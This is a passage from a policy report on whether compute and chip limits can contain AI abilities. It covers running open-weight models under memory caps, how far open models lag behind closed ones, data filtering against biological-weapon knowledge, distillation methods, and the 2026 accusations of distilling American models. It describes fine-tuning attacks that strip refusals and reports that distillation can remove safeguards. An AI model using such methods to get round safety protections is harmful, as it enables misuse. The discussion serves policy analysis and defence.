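If governments set Barnett's cap on the memory of uninspected clusters at 1.28 terabytes, the memory of sixteen H100s, K3 in its published form would be too large to fit on one. But an owner could compress the weights further, to 3 bits each, probably with some loss of quality. They would then take up 1.05 terabytes and fit.

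The cap would also have to cover ordinary computer memory, which llama.cpp used in 2023 to run LLaMA without any AI chip. A large server can hold 2 terabytes of this memory. The server would have to read about 58 gigabytes of active weights for each token, so at 500 gigabytes a second it could produce at most eight or nine tokens a second. One person willing to wait could use it, though it would be far too slow for a business.

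Smaller models also catch up. An analysis from August 2025, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. A memory cap that prevents K3 from running would not prevent a much smaller model with the same abilities from running, including one distilled from K3.

### How many people one cluster can serve

Each conversation needs working memory in addition to the memory that holds the weights. Most models store data for each token they process, so memory use grows with the length of the text. K3 does this in 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 keep a fixed-size summary, which makes memory use manageable for very long texts but takes up a lot of memory even for a short question.

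SGLang's software can handle between 60 and 101 requests at once on eight B300s, depending on the number format and whether a speed-up is switched on. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) says the model barely fits on such a machine. Sixteen H200s have about the same amount of memory left over, so their limit is probably similar.

Chip supply therefore limits how much K3 can be used. At a hundred requests per machine, serving a million simultaneous requests would take 10,000 machines, or 80,000 B300s. Large installations can serve more requests per chip by spreading the weights over more chips, which frees memory on each. But a small group could run several dozen copies of an AI agent day and night on sixteen H200s.

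The ceiling also rises as software improves, even with the same model and chips. vLLM produced 118 tokens a second for a single user when running K3 on sixteen NVIDIA GB300 chips. Adding a small model to guess several tokens ahead, with K3 checking the guesses in one pass, raised this to 370. The gain shrinks when the machine serves many users at once. vLLM's developers also report that another method raised total output by 40 percent in early tests under some workloads.

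### How far open models trail closed ones

Published weights matter less to a regulator if they are always years out of date. Epoch AI measures the delay with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models on a single scale even when they were tested on different benchmarks. A statistical model estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then gives each AI model the score that best accounts for its results.

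In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models of any kind by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap varied a great deal. In 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model's score until OpenAI released o1-mini. As of May 2026, the average gap for the year so far was four months, or 8 points on the index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

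The increase from three months to four is weak evidence of a widening gap, because Epoch AI changed its method. For the three-month figure, it drew one line for the best open models and another for the best models overall, and measured the time between them at each level of ability. For the four-month figure, it took the best open model available on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and looked for the last date on which the overall leader was not significantly better than that model.

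"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as level with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If the open model must have the higher score, the gap grows from four months to six.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why even this may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. The leading closed companies also don't always release their best models, and the index can only rank models with enough public results. scaling01 adds that the index doesn't measure efficiency. If an open model needs more computation to reach the same answer, whoever runs it gets less work from the same chips, and that is a serious handicap when chips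 are scarce.

Epoch AI had published no newer general figure by late November 2026. In July, scaling01 calculated a preliminary index score of 155.5 for K3, which placed it between two OpenAI models, with a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Trend lines fitted to Chinese and American models gave a lag of about six months. Epoch AI's later figures cover particular skills. Open models trailed by about seven months in a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, and by six to seven months in hacking.

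All these figures measure how long ago closed models were as good as open ones are now. That is the useful measure for judging an input limit, because it describes what the public already holds when the limit takes effect. If every developer had stopped training in the autumn of 2026, anyone with enough hardware could still have run a model about as good as the best closed ones of four to seven months earlier. With METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, that model could handle tasks between a half and a quarter as long as those the best closed models could handle.

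Open models may take longer to match today's best closed ones. scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would take eleven months, until around March 2027, to match Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model that Anthropic launched in April 2026. An effective limit on training could prevent that and preserve the closed models' lead, provided that nobody stole or published their weights.

### Leaving an ability out before publication

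Developers cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, but they can choose beforehand what to train it on. Training it to refuse dangerous requests offers little protection, since fine-tuning can remove the refusals. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data is more promising, because fine-tuning then has no such knowledge to uncover.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, published that August by a group that included EleutherAI, a nonprofit research organization, and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. The models differed mainly in how the researchers had filtered the training text for knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon. For some models, the researchers removed every document flagged by a list of keywords. For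 others, they used a small classifier to check the flagged documents and kept the ones it rated harmless. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the training computation.

They tested the filtered models on a public set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge. They set aside questions that a model could answer by spotting patterns in the answer choices. The filtered models did little better than guessing on the rest, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

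The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on texts about biological threats. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few dozen steps of such fine-tuning. The filtered models showed substantial resistance through 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best older method in the comparison.

That is a strong result against a careless or hurried attacker, but the attack used little computation by the draft treaty's standards. At six operations per weight per token, it took about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, which sixteen H100s at the treaty's assumed speed could do in 13 minutes. In a week they could do 800 times as much. A determined attacker would be more likely to run short of suitable text than of computation, because 300 million tokens is already a lot on such a narrow subject. Filtering therefore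 works best where the dangerous knowledge is rare and hard to collect.

Filtering the training data also works only when the model has to rely on memory. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant facts into the prompt, as a search tool would, the filtered models could use them. Another safeguard made this harder, but no combination they tried held up against someone who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. A more capable model would presumably make better use of the same documents, but the experiment cannot show how much better, because its models were about 400 times smaller than K3.

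Some abilities would be much harder to filter out than knowledge of how to grow a particular pathogen, which appears in a limited number of documents. Skill at finding flaws in software, for example, develops from ordinary programming, so a developer who removed all the relevant code from the training data would have a poor programming model to sell.

In a January 2026 follow-up, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, which eases the worry about size. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to neighboring subjects for the same loss of medical ability. The largest filtered models did about as well on medical text as unfiltered ones trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. These models were still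 small, and medicine is a far broader subject than biological weapons, so the exact factor may not carry over.

Some developers already filter hazardous material out of their training data. OpenAI removed text on hazardous biology before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It also fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology, with access to a web browser. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the fine-tuned model was still less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, and at most slightly ahead of other open models. That suggests the release added little to what the public could already do, though it doesn't show how much the filter contributed.

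Moonshot's published results don't show whether K3 has dangerous knowledge of this kind. As scaling01 points out, none of the 35 original tests was about biology, chemistry or hacking. The page released with the weights lists more tests, but the only security tasks it mentions are part of a programming test that Moonshot built.

Developers have to filter training data before or during the main training run, so filtering can't change a model that has already been released. A developer who regretted a release would have to train a replacement from scratch on filtered data. Under the MIRI draft, training a replacement for K3 would exceed the 10^24 FLOP ceiling, but the unfiltered original would still be legal to run.

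## DeepSeek-R1 and the low cost of passing on ability

Distillation can spread a model's abilities even when its file stays private. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how few resources this now took. It published a strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, along with six smaller models trained on text from R1's development. One of the six, small enough to run on a single chip, came close to R1 on a hard mathematics exam.

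This kind of training needs a capable teacher model and a decent student model to start from, and plenty of both still exist after an input limit takes effect.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name. The paper starts from the fact that a trained classifier computes a probability for every category. Given a picture of a BMW, it assigns "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one still many times larger than the probability it assigns "carrot". Such ratios carry information about how the model generalizes that an ordinary label ("car") leaves out.

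Probabilities that small have almost no effect on training, so Hinton and his coauthors softened them. A network first computes a raw score z for each category and then converts the scores into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i ÷ T) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j ÷ T)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Suppose the scores are 10 for car, 5 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. At T = 1 the probabilities are 99.3, 0.7 and 0.005 percent. At T = 5 they are 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 percent. The order is the same, but the probabilities of the wrong answers are now large enough for a student to learn from them.

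During training, teacher and student process the same example at the same high temperature, and the computer adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. If the correct answers are known, a second term rewards the student for getting them right:

loss = (1 − λ) × H(correct answer, student at T = 1) + λ × T² × H(teacher at T, student at T)

H is the cross-entropy, −Σ p_i log q_i, which is smallest when the student's probabilities q match the target p. λ sets the balance between the terms, and Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a fairly low weight on the correct answers. The factor T² compensates for the temperature, which scales the gradients of the teacher's term by 1/T². After training, the student runs at T = 1.

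They tried this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When they trained the small network to match the large one's outputs at a temperature of 20, it made 74. In another trial, they removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected its general bias against answering "3", it recognized 98.6 percent of the threes in the test, although it had trained on none. It had learned the shape from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

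In a language model, the categories are the possible next tokens. Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so a Qwen2.5 teacher supplies about 150,000 probabilities at every position in a text. These probabilities contain a lot of information for training a student, but only someone who runs the teacher, or whose supplier discloses the probabilities, can use them.

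### Training on text the teacher wrote

A customer of a closed model usually sees only the text it produces, and the second form of distillation needs nothing more. The developer of the student collects questions, has the teacher answer them, and throws out bad answers, for example by comparing the final result with a known solution. The student then trains on the remaining text in the ordinary way, one token after another:

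loss = −Σ log q(next token in the teacher's text)

At each position the student learns from a single token instead of a full set of probabilities, so each example contains less information. But the student can have a different design and vocabulary from the teacher. Once somebody has saved or published the teacher's text, other people can train on it years later, even if the teacher was a closed model that has since been withdrawn.

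### DeepSeek's six students

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company made it from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a general model it had already trained. In reinforcement learning, the model attempted each question 16 times, a program checked the final answers, and training made the successful attempts more likely. The first version, R1-Zero, learned without worked solutions from people. Its score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Further rounds of training produced R1.

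To make the training examples, DeepSeek sampled several answers to each question from an intermediate version of R1 and kept the correct ones. It also dropped text that mixed languages or was hard to read. This left about 600,000 examples of reasoning. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translation and factual questions, some of them taken from V3's training data. The full set had 804,745 examples with an average length of 5,355 tokens. Creating it took about 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed.

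The company then fine-tuned six open-weight Qwen and Llama models on this text for two or three passes, without reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on its first try. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level science, and LiveCodeBench is a test of programming.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
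| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student, 70 billion weights | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
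| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

R1 has 671 billion weights, about 21 times as many as the 32-billion-weight student. At 4 bits per weight, the student takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good consumer graphics card. The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME, a mathematics test, but did much worse in science and programming, so its AIME score is weak evidence of general ability.

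DeepSeek's figures may somewhat overstate the students' performance. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) reports results for the same models, including on the 2025 exam, which took place after DeepSeek had released them. In these results, the 32-billion-parameter student scores 58.3 on the 2024 exam and 49.6 on the 2025 exam, compared with 79.8 and 70.0 for R1. That is a little over 70 percent of its teacher's score in both years, whereas DeepSeek's own figures suggest about 90 percent.

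The comparison with reinforcement learning matters most for policy. DeepSeek took the same 32-billion-parameter base model and trained it by the method that had worked for R1-Zero. The training ran for more than 10,000 steps of 512 attempts each, or over five million attempts in total. The resulting model scored 47.0 on AIME, while the distilled version scored 72.6 and was also ahead on the other tests. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions that the model finds itself, whereas the distilled version was given finished solutions from a much larger model.

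The difference was even wider for smaller models. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on 7-billion and 16-billion-parameter models brought no meaningful gain on AIME, and a later run on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model reached 22.3. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model, built on a newer version of that mathematics model, reached 55.5.

These figures exclude the compute used to train the teacher. R1's post-training took 147,000 chip-hours, on top of the much larger amount used to train V3-Base. But a developer only has to train a teacher once, and can then use it to train any number of students.

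### A thousand examples

Muennighoff and colleagues, mostly from Stanford and the University of Washington, looked for the simplest way to produce a reasoning model. They gathered 59,029 questions from sources such as science olympiads, entrance exams and Stanford's doctoral exams in statistics. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking wrote out reasoning and an answer for each. The researchers removed badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could solve. From the rest they chose 1,000, spread over 50 subjects and weighted toward questions that had needed long reasoning.

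They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples, going through them five times. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. The model solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems before fine-tuning and 15 after. A simple trick at inference raised that to 17, compared with 18 for the teacher.

These scores are rough because the test had only 30 problems, but the rest of the experiment supports the same conclusion. Training on 1,000 randomly chosen examples gave 11 correct answers, so careful selection probably helped. Training on all 59,000 gave 16 and took 394 chip-hours. By the researchers' own grading, only 53.6 percent of the teacher's answers in the chosen set were right. Since the student improved this much from a thousand examples, nearly half of them wrong, it can't have been learning mainly facts.

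Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the model could already reason, because its original training data contained a great deal of reasoning, and that the examples only activated this ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes further and treats the result as showing that the ability is latent in the pretrained weights. The evidence fits that reading well, though it doesn't prove it. If it is right, regulators who test a model before a limit takes effect will underestimate its ability unless they also try this kind of fine-tuning. A test of the original Qwen model would have shown it solving 8 problems, rather than the 17 it could solve after fine-tuning.

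A week after releasing s1, the group replaced Gemini's reasoning with R1's on the same 1,000 questions. On the 2025 exam, the score without any tricks rose from 26.7 to 50.0 percent, matching DeepSeek's student, which had trained on 800 times as many examples. But the group's student had a head start, because Alibaba had already trained the Instruct version of Qwen on more than a million post-training examples and with reinforcement learning, while DeepSeek began with the base model. The choice of teacher also mattered. Reasoning from Claude 3.7 produced a worse student than reasoning from R1, which the teachers' reputations would not have predicted. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey from August, describes versions of the revised model in several sizes, so other people can start from whichever one fits their hardware.

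### Counting the operations

The rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each token can be written as

FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

For each token, the computer does about two operations per weight to produce the output and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. It repeats these operations for every token on each pass through the data.

Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2024) gives 18 trillion tokens of pre-training data. For the 32-billion model that makes

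6 × (32 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek's 804,745 examples average 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total, and s1's contain 4.7 million. The last row of the table is hypothetical and shows what it would take to train Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active weights, on as many tokens as DeepSeek used to train its student models.

| Training run | Tokens × passes | FLOP | Compared with 10^22 |
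|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training Qwen2.5-32B | 18 trillion × 1 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 346 times as much |
| Distilling R1 into it | 4.3 billion × 2 or 3 | 1.7 to 2.5 × 10^21 | about a fifth |
| s1 | 4.7 million × 5 | 4.5 × 10^18 | about 1/2,200 |
| Same course for Kimi K3 | 4.3 billion × 2 or 3 | 5.4 to 8.1 × 10^21 | about two thirds |

The sixteen H100s that trained s1 could have done at most 2.5 × 10^19 operations in 26 minutes at full 16-bit speed, so the true number can't be far above the estimate.

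The MIRI draft treaty would have forbidden the original training of Qwen2.5-32B, but distilling R1 into that model would have used less than 10^22 FLOP, too little even to require reporting. An uninspected cluster of sixteen H100s could do the distillation in 29 to 44 hours at the speed the draft assumes, or in seven to ten days at the slower speed s1 achieved in practice.

A ban on large training runs could therefore stop the next base model while leaving every earlier one open to improvement. Alibaba published the 32-billion-parameter model under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Anyone who downloads and fine-tunes it benefits from the 3.5 × 10^24 operations already spent on training it and adds less than a thousandth as many.

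Lowering the threshold wouldn't fix this. To catch a run the size of s1, governments would have to require reports for any training run above about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, which one H100 can do in a little over an hour at the draft's assumed speed. Universities and small companies routinely train at that scale for harmless purposes.

### Where imitation stops

Two years before R1, this kind of distillation looked disappointing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's conversations. Paid raters judged about 70 percent of the best student's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge, programming and problem solving, the students did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organized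 style. In one example, a student answered a technical question in almost the same layout as ChatGPT but got the content completely wrong.

Narrow imitation worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of one factual quiz, and a student model trained on them soon came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that quiz. They also found that starting from a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data, and they advised developers of open models to focus on building better base models.

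The later results, including R1's, mostly fit the 2023 findings. The amount of data can't explain why the later students did better, because s1 succeeded with a small fraction of what the 2023 students got. But by 2025 the base models were much stronger, and the training examples showed full working on hard problems instead of casual conversation. The gains were also largest in the subject of the training examples. s1 doubled its score on AIME, a math competition, while its score on the science test rose from 49.0 to 59.6.

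Because distillation depends on the base model, an input limit has some effect. If the best available base models stop improving, each new round of distillation will probably produce smaller gains. How much smaller is uncertain, because most of these experiments used exam questions with short answers. The agents of 2026 work for hours with many tools, and passing on that skill may take longer and more varied examples.

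A large study at Apple measured when a teacher is worth having at all. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students from scratch by matching probabilities, using teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights. They built on a standard formula for ordinary training:

L(N, D) = E + (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^γ

L is the model's average error in predicting text, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can avoid, and researchers fit the other constants to experiments. Adding weights or data reduces the error, with diminishing returns. Busbridge and colleagues fitted a similar law for distilled students, in which the only property of the teacher that affects the student's error is the teacher's own error.

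If a good teacher model already exists, a student learns more from a given amount of computation through distillation than through ordinary training, up to a point that depends on the student's size. With enough data, ordinary training catches up. If a developer would have to train a teacher for a single student, training the student directly is a better use of the computation. A limit on training makes distillation more attractive, because good teachers already exist and nobody may build better ones.

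The study also confirmed the capacity gap, in which a teacher stronger than some threshold produces a worse student because the student can no longer imitate it. This limits how much of a frontier model's ability anyone could transfer to a very small one, at least in a single step. The experiments covered pre-training, not the fine-tuning that DeepSeek and Muennighoff's group did, so the exact thresholds may not apply to their work.

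Imitation alone is also a poor way to surpass the teacher, since a perfect copy would only equal it. Busbridge and colleagues did find some students that predicted text slightly better than their teachers. Selecting the teacher's successful tries can also help. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the AIME problems on an average try, but it solved 90 percent at least once in 64 tries, so a student trained only on the successful tries could in principle beat R1's average. Still, none of DeepSeek's students matched R1 on a first try, and s1 finished just behind Gemini. To clearly surpass its teacher, a model needs feedback from another source, such as a program that checks its answers.

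These results fit the view of Bengio and colleagues that distillation spreads abilities without directly advancing the best models. That is fairly reassuring to someone worried about a first superintelligence, but much less so to someone worried about how many people can use a dangerous ability that one closed model already has.

### Getting more from an old model

R1 is itself an improved version of an existing model. DeepSeek had already turned V3-Base into an ordinary chatbot, DeepSeek-V3, which scored 39.2 on AIME. R1, built from the same base, scored 79.8. In programming, scores rose from 36.2 to 65.9 on LiveCodeBench, but only from 42.0 to 49.2 on a test of real software repairs, where DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning. R1 was slightly worse than V3 at following detailed instructions.

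DeepSeek said R1's post-training cost $294,000. It took 147,000 hours of H800 chip time, which would be about 5 × 10^23 FLOP if the chips ran at full speed. Chips sit idle part of the time, so the actual total was lower and could be above or below the draft treaty's post-training cap of 10^23 FLOP. The cap could therefore hinder training another R1, but not teaching its methods to other models.

Some improvements need no training, such as asking a model the same question many times and taking the most common answer. With 64 answers per question, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student rose from 72.6 to 83.3 on AIME, above R1's score for a single answer. The 7-billion-parameter student rose from 55.5 to the same 83.3. If the answers were equally long, 64 from the 7-billion model would take about 12 times as much computation as one from R1, but they would run on hardware too small to hold R1.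 GPT-4o gained only four points from voting because its most common answer was usually wrong. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, so it is little help with an essay or a large piece of software.

s1's trick was simpler. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, the software suppressed the stop and added the word "Wait". The model would then often go back over its work and correct a mistake. This solved two more AIME problems, and the benefit leveled off after about six repetitions.

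Tools can make a larger difference than either. When DeepSeek released R1, the model could not use a search engine or a calculator. The company expected these tools, and programs that run and test code, to extend what the model could do. Connecting a model to such tools is ordinary programming, and anyone who does it can publish the result for everyone to use.

### Falling prices

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In its example, scoring 75 percent on a doctoral-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. At 13-fold a year, the drop over 18 months would have been about 47-fold, so single cases can differ greatly from the average. *The Price of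 Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold a year for AIME problems to as much as 1,000-fold for the price of tokens at some levels of performance.

Distillation is only one cause of this, and DeepSeek's students show roughly how much it contributes. R1 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, and the student with 32 billion weights uses all of them, so it saves memory but needs nearly as much computation per token as R1. The 14-billion student cuts computation per token by a factor of 2.6 but scores ten points lower than R1 on AIME. A single round of distillation is therefore useful but falls well short of 13-fold. Prices also fall because of newer chips, software that serves more customers on the same chip, designs that use few weights per token, better training data and competition between sellers. Epoch AI's figure combines all these effects.

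An input limit would not stop every cause of falling prices. A ceiling on training would end the savings that come from better base models, and a freeze on chip production would end those from newer hardware and might make chips more expensive to rent. Distillation into old models would continue under either rule, as would improvements in the software that runs them. Nobody has measured how fast prices would fall from those two causes alone. If prices fell only 3-fold a year, a job that costs $900 when the limit takes effect would cost $100 two years later.

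## Distillation of American models under chip export controls

DeepSeek distilled its small models from a larger model of its own. In 2026, American companies and officials accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of also distilling American models on a very large scale. This could weaken input limits such as the US controls on chip exports to China, because Chinese developers need fewer of the restricted chips if they can get the benefit of American computing by training on a model's answers.

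The terms of those controls keep changing. In January, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export licenses, eased its policy on Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). In May, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking a license before supplying advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even one operating abroad. Chinese companies could still rent time on American chips in overseas data centers owned by others, and many did until November.

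### The accusations of 2026

On February 12, OpenAI sent Congress a memo titled *Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI*. OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to take American capabilities, according to Yusuf Mahmood's testimony to the House select committee on China. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, adds that OpenAI believed DeepSeek had kept doing this through the past year. Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI also warned that distillation often removes safeguards, making misuse in biology or chemistry easier.

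Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to three Chinese developers, who had used about 24,000 accounts that it called fraudulent. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and concentrated on programming and tool use. Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, had over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek had over 150,000.

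DeepSeek may have gained more than its small share suggests. In some requests, it had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and a developer can use such grades as the reward in reinforcement learning. Its 150,000 exchanges are also 150 times the number of examples that s1 needed.

By September the counts were much higher. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven Chinese developers. The table lists the counts for five of them, with daily averages calculated from the stated periods.

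| Developer | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 |

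At its July rate, DeepSeek would have matched its February total in just over four hours. Anthropic says Alibaba used the material to help train three generations of its Qwen models.

An exchange did not necessarily become a training example, however. By Anthropic's account, Moonshot and DeepSeek answered some of their own customers' requests with Claude, and Moonshot saved at least some of the results for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with these companies and has consistently supported chip controls. It attributes the campaigns to them with high confidence, but based largely on account data that outsiders cannot inspect.

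The US government adopted the accusation in a memorandum, NSTM-4, which Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* dates to April 23. In it, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distill American models. He acknowledged that the resulting models fall short of the originals' full performance, according to Asia Times. The memorandum committed the government to share intelligence with American AI companies and to explore ways to hold the distillers accountable, The Next Web reported, but it imposed no sanctions.

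A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a stronger measure, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes the bill as requiring the government to assess such campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and as authorizing sanctions against them. The State Department then instructed its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments, according to a cable described in Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026).

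In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since 2024 and said the Chinese government probably knew, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

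China's Commerce Ministry had already responded to the charge in the summer, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3 and threatened sanctions. The ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that developers in both countries widely practice distillation, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

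### What the Chinese documents describe

The blanket denial is hard to reconcile with what Chinese researchers have published. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), carried by AsiaOne. It found that the use of American models' output had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial work.

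In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o1. They translated the answers with a cheaper OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used them to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. If these examples were as long as the ones DeepSeek later used to train its distilled models, one pass through them would take about seven H100 chip-hours. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

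Alibaba's researchers described a more systematic process in April 2025. They had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from the university and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems and trained a smaller model to do the planning.

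A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can pay for one expensive answer and use it again and again. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but Reuters found none that instructed companies to distill American models.

Distillation is not illegal in itself. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' output to build competing models, so some distillation may break a contract. At a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that some of it could also amount to intellectual property theft. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against actual theft but made no concrete commitment, according to a US official familiar with the exchange.

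These papers prove that Chinese developers have trained models on the output of American models. They can't show how much this helped, because researchers publish small projects more readily than the methods used to train a company's best model.

### How much distillation explains

The same US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The three agencies' September advisory, as quoted by CyberScoop, placed distillation at the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Anthropic used milder wording, attributing the companies' advances "in significant part" to American models.

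Nobody in this argument is disinterested. The official view supports penalties against Chinese companies, whose staff would naturally rather credit their own engineering.

Independent estimates of the gap are easier to find than estimates of its cause. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for sanctions but acknowledges that outsiders can hardly measure how much a given campaign improves a model. It puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at about seven months. It also cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis, which found that the United States had about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14 percent.

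Those two figures allow a rough check on whether distillation is needed to explain the lag. A developer with 5.3 times less computing power can match a rival's model once better methods have cut the computation needed by the same factor. At the slowest rate Barnett cites, threefold a year, that takes 18 months, so a lag of only seven would need some other explanation. At the fastest rate, sixtyfold a year, it takes five months, so a seven-month lag would be possible without distillation. Growth in China's own supply of chips would shorten both times. National shares of computing power are also only a rough guide to what one company can use. The size of the lag is therefore compatible with either side's account.

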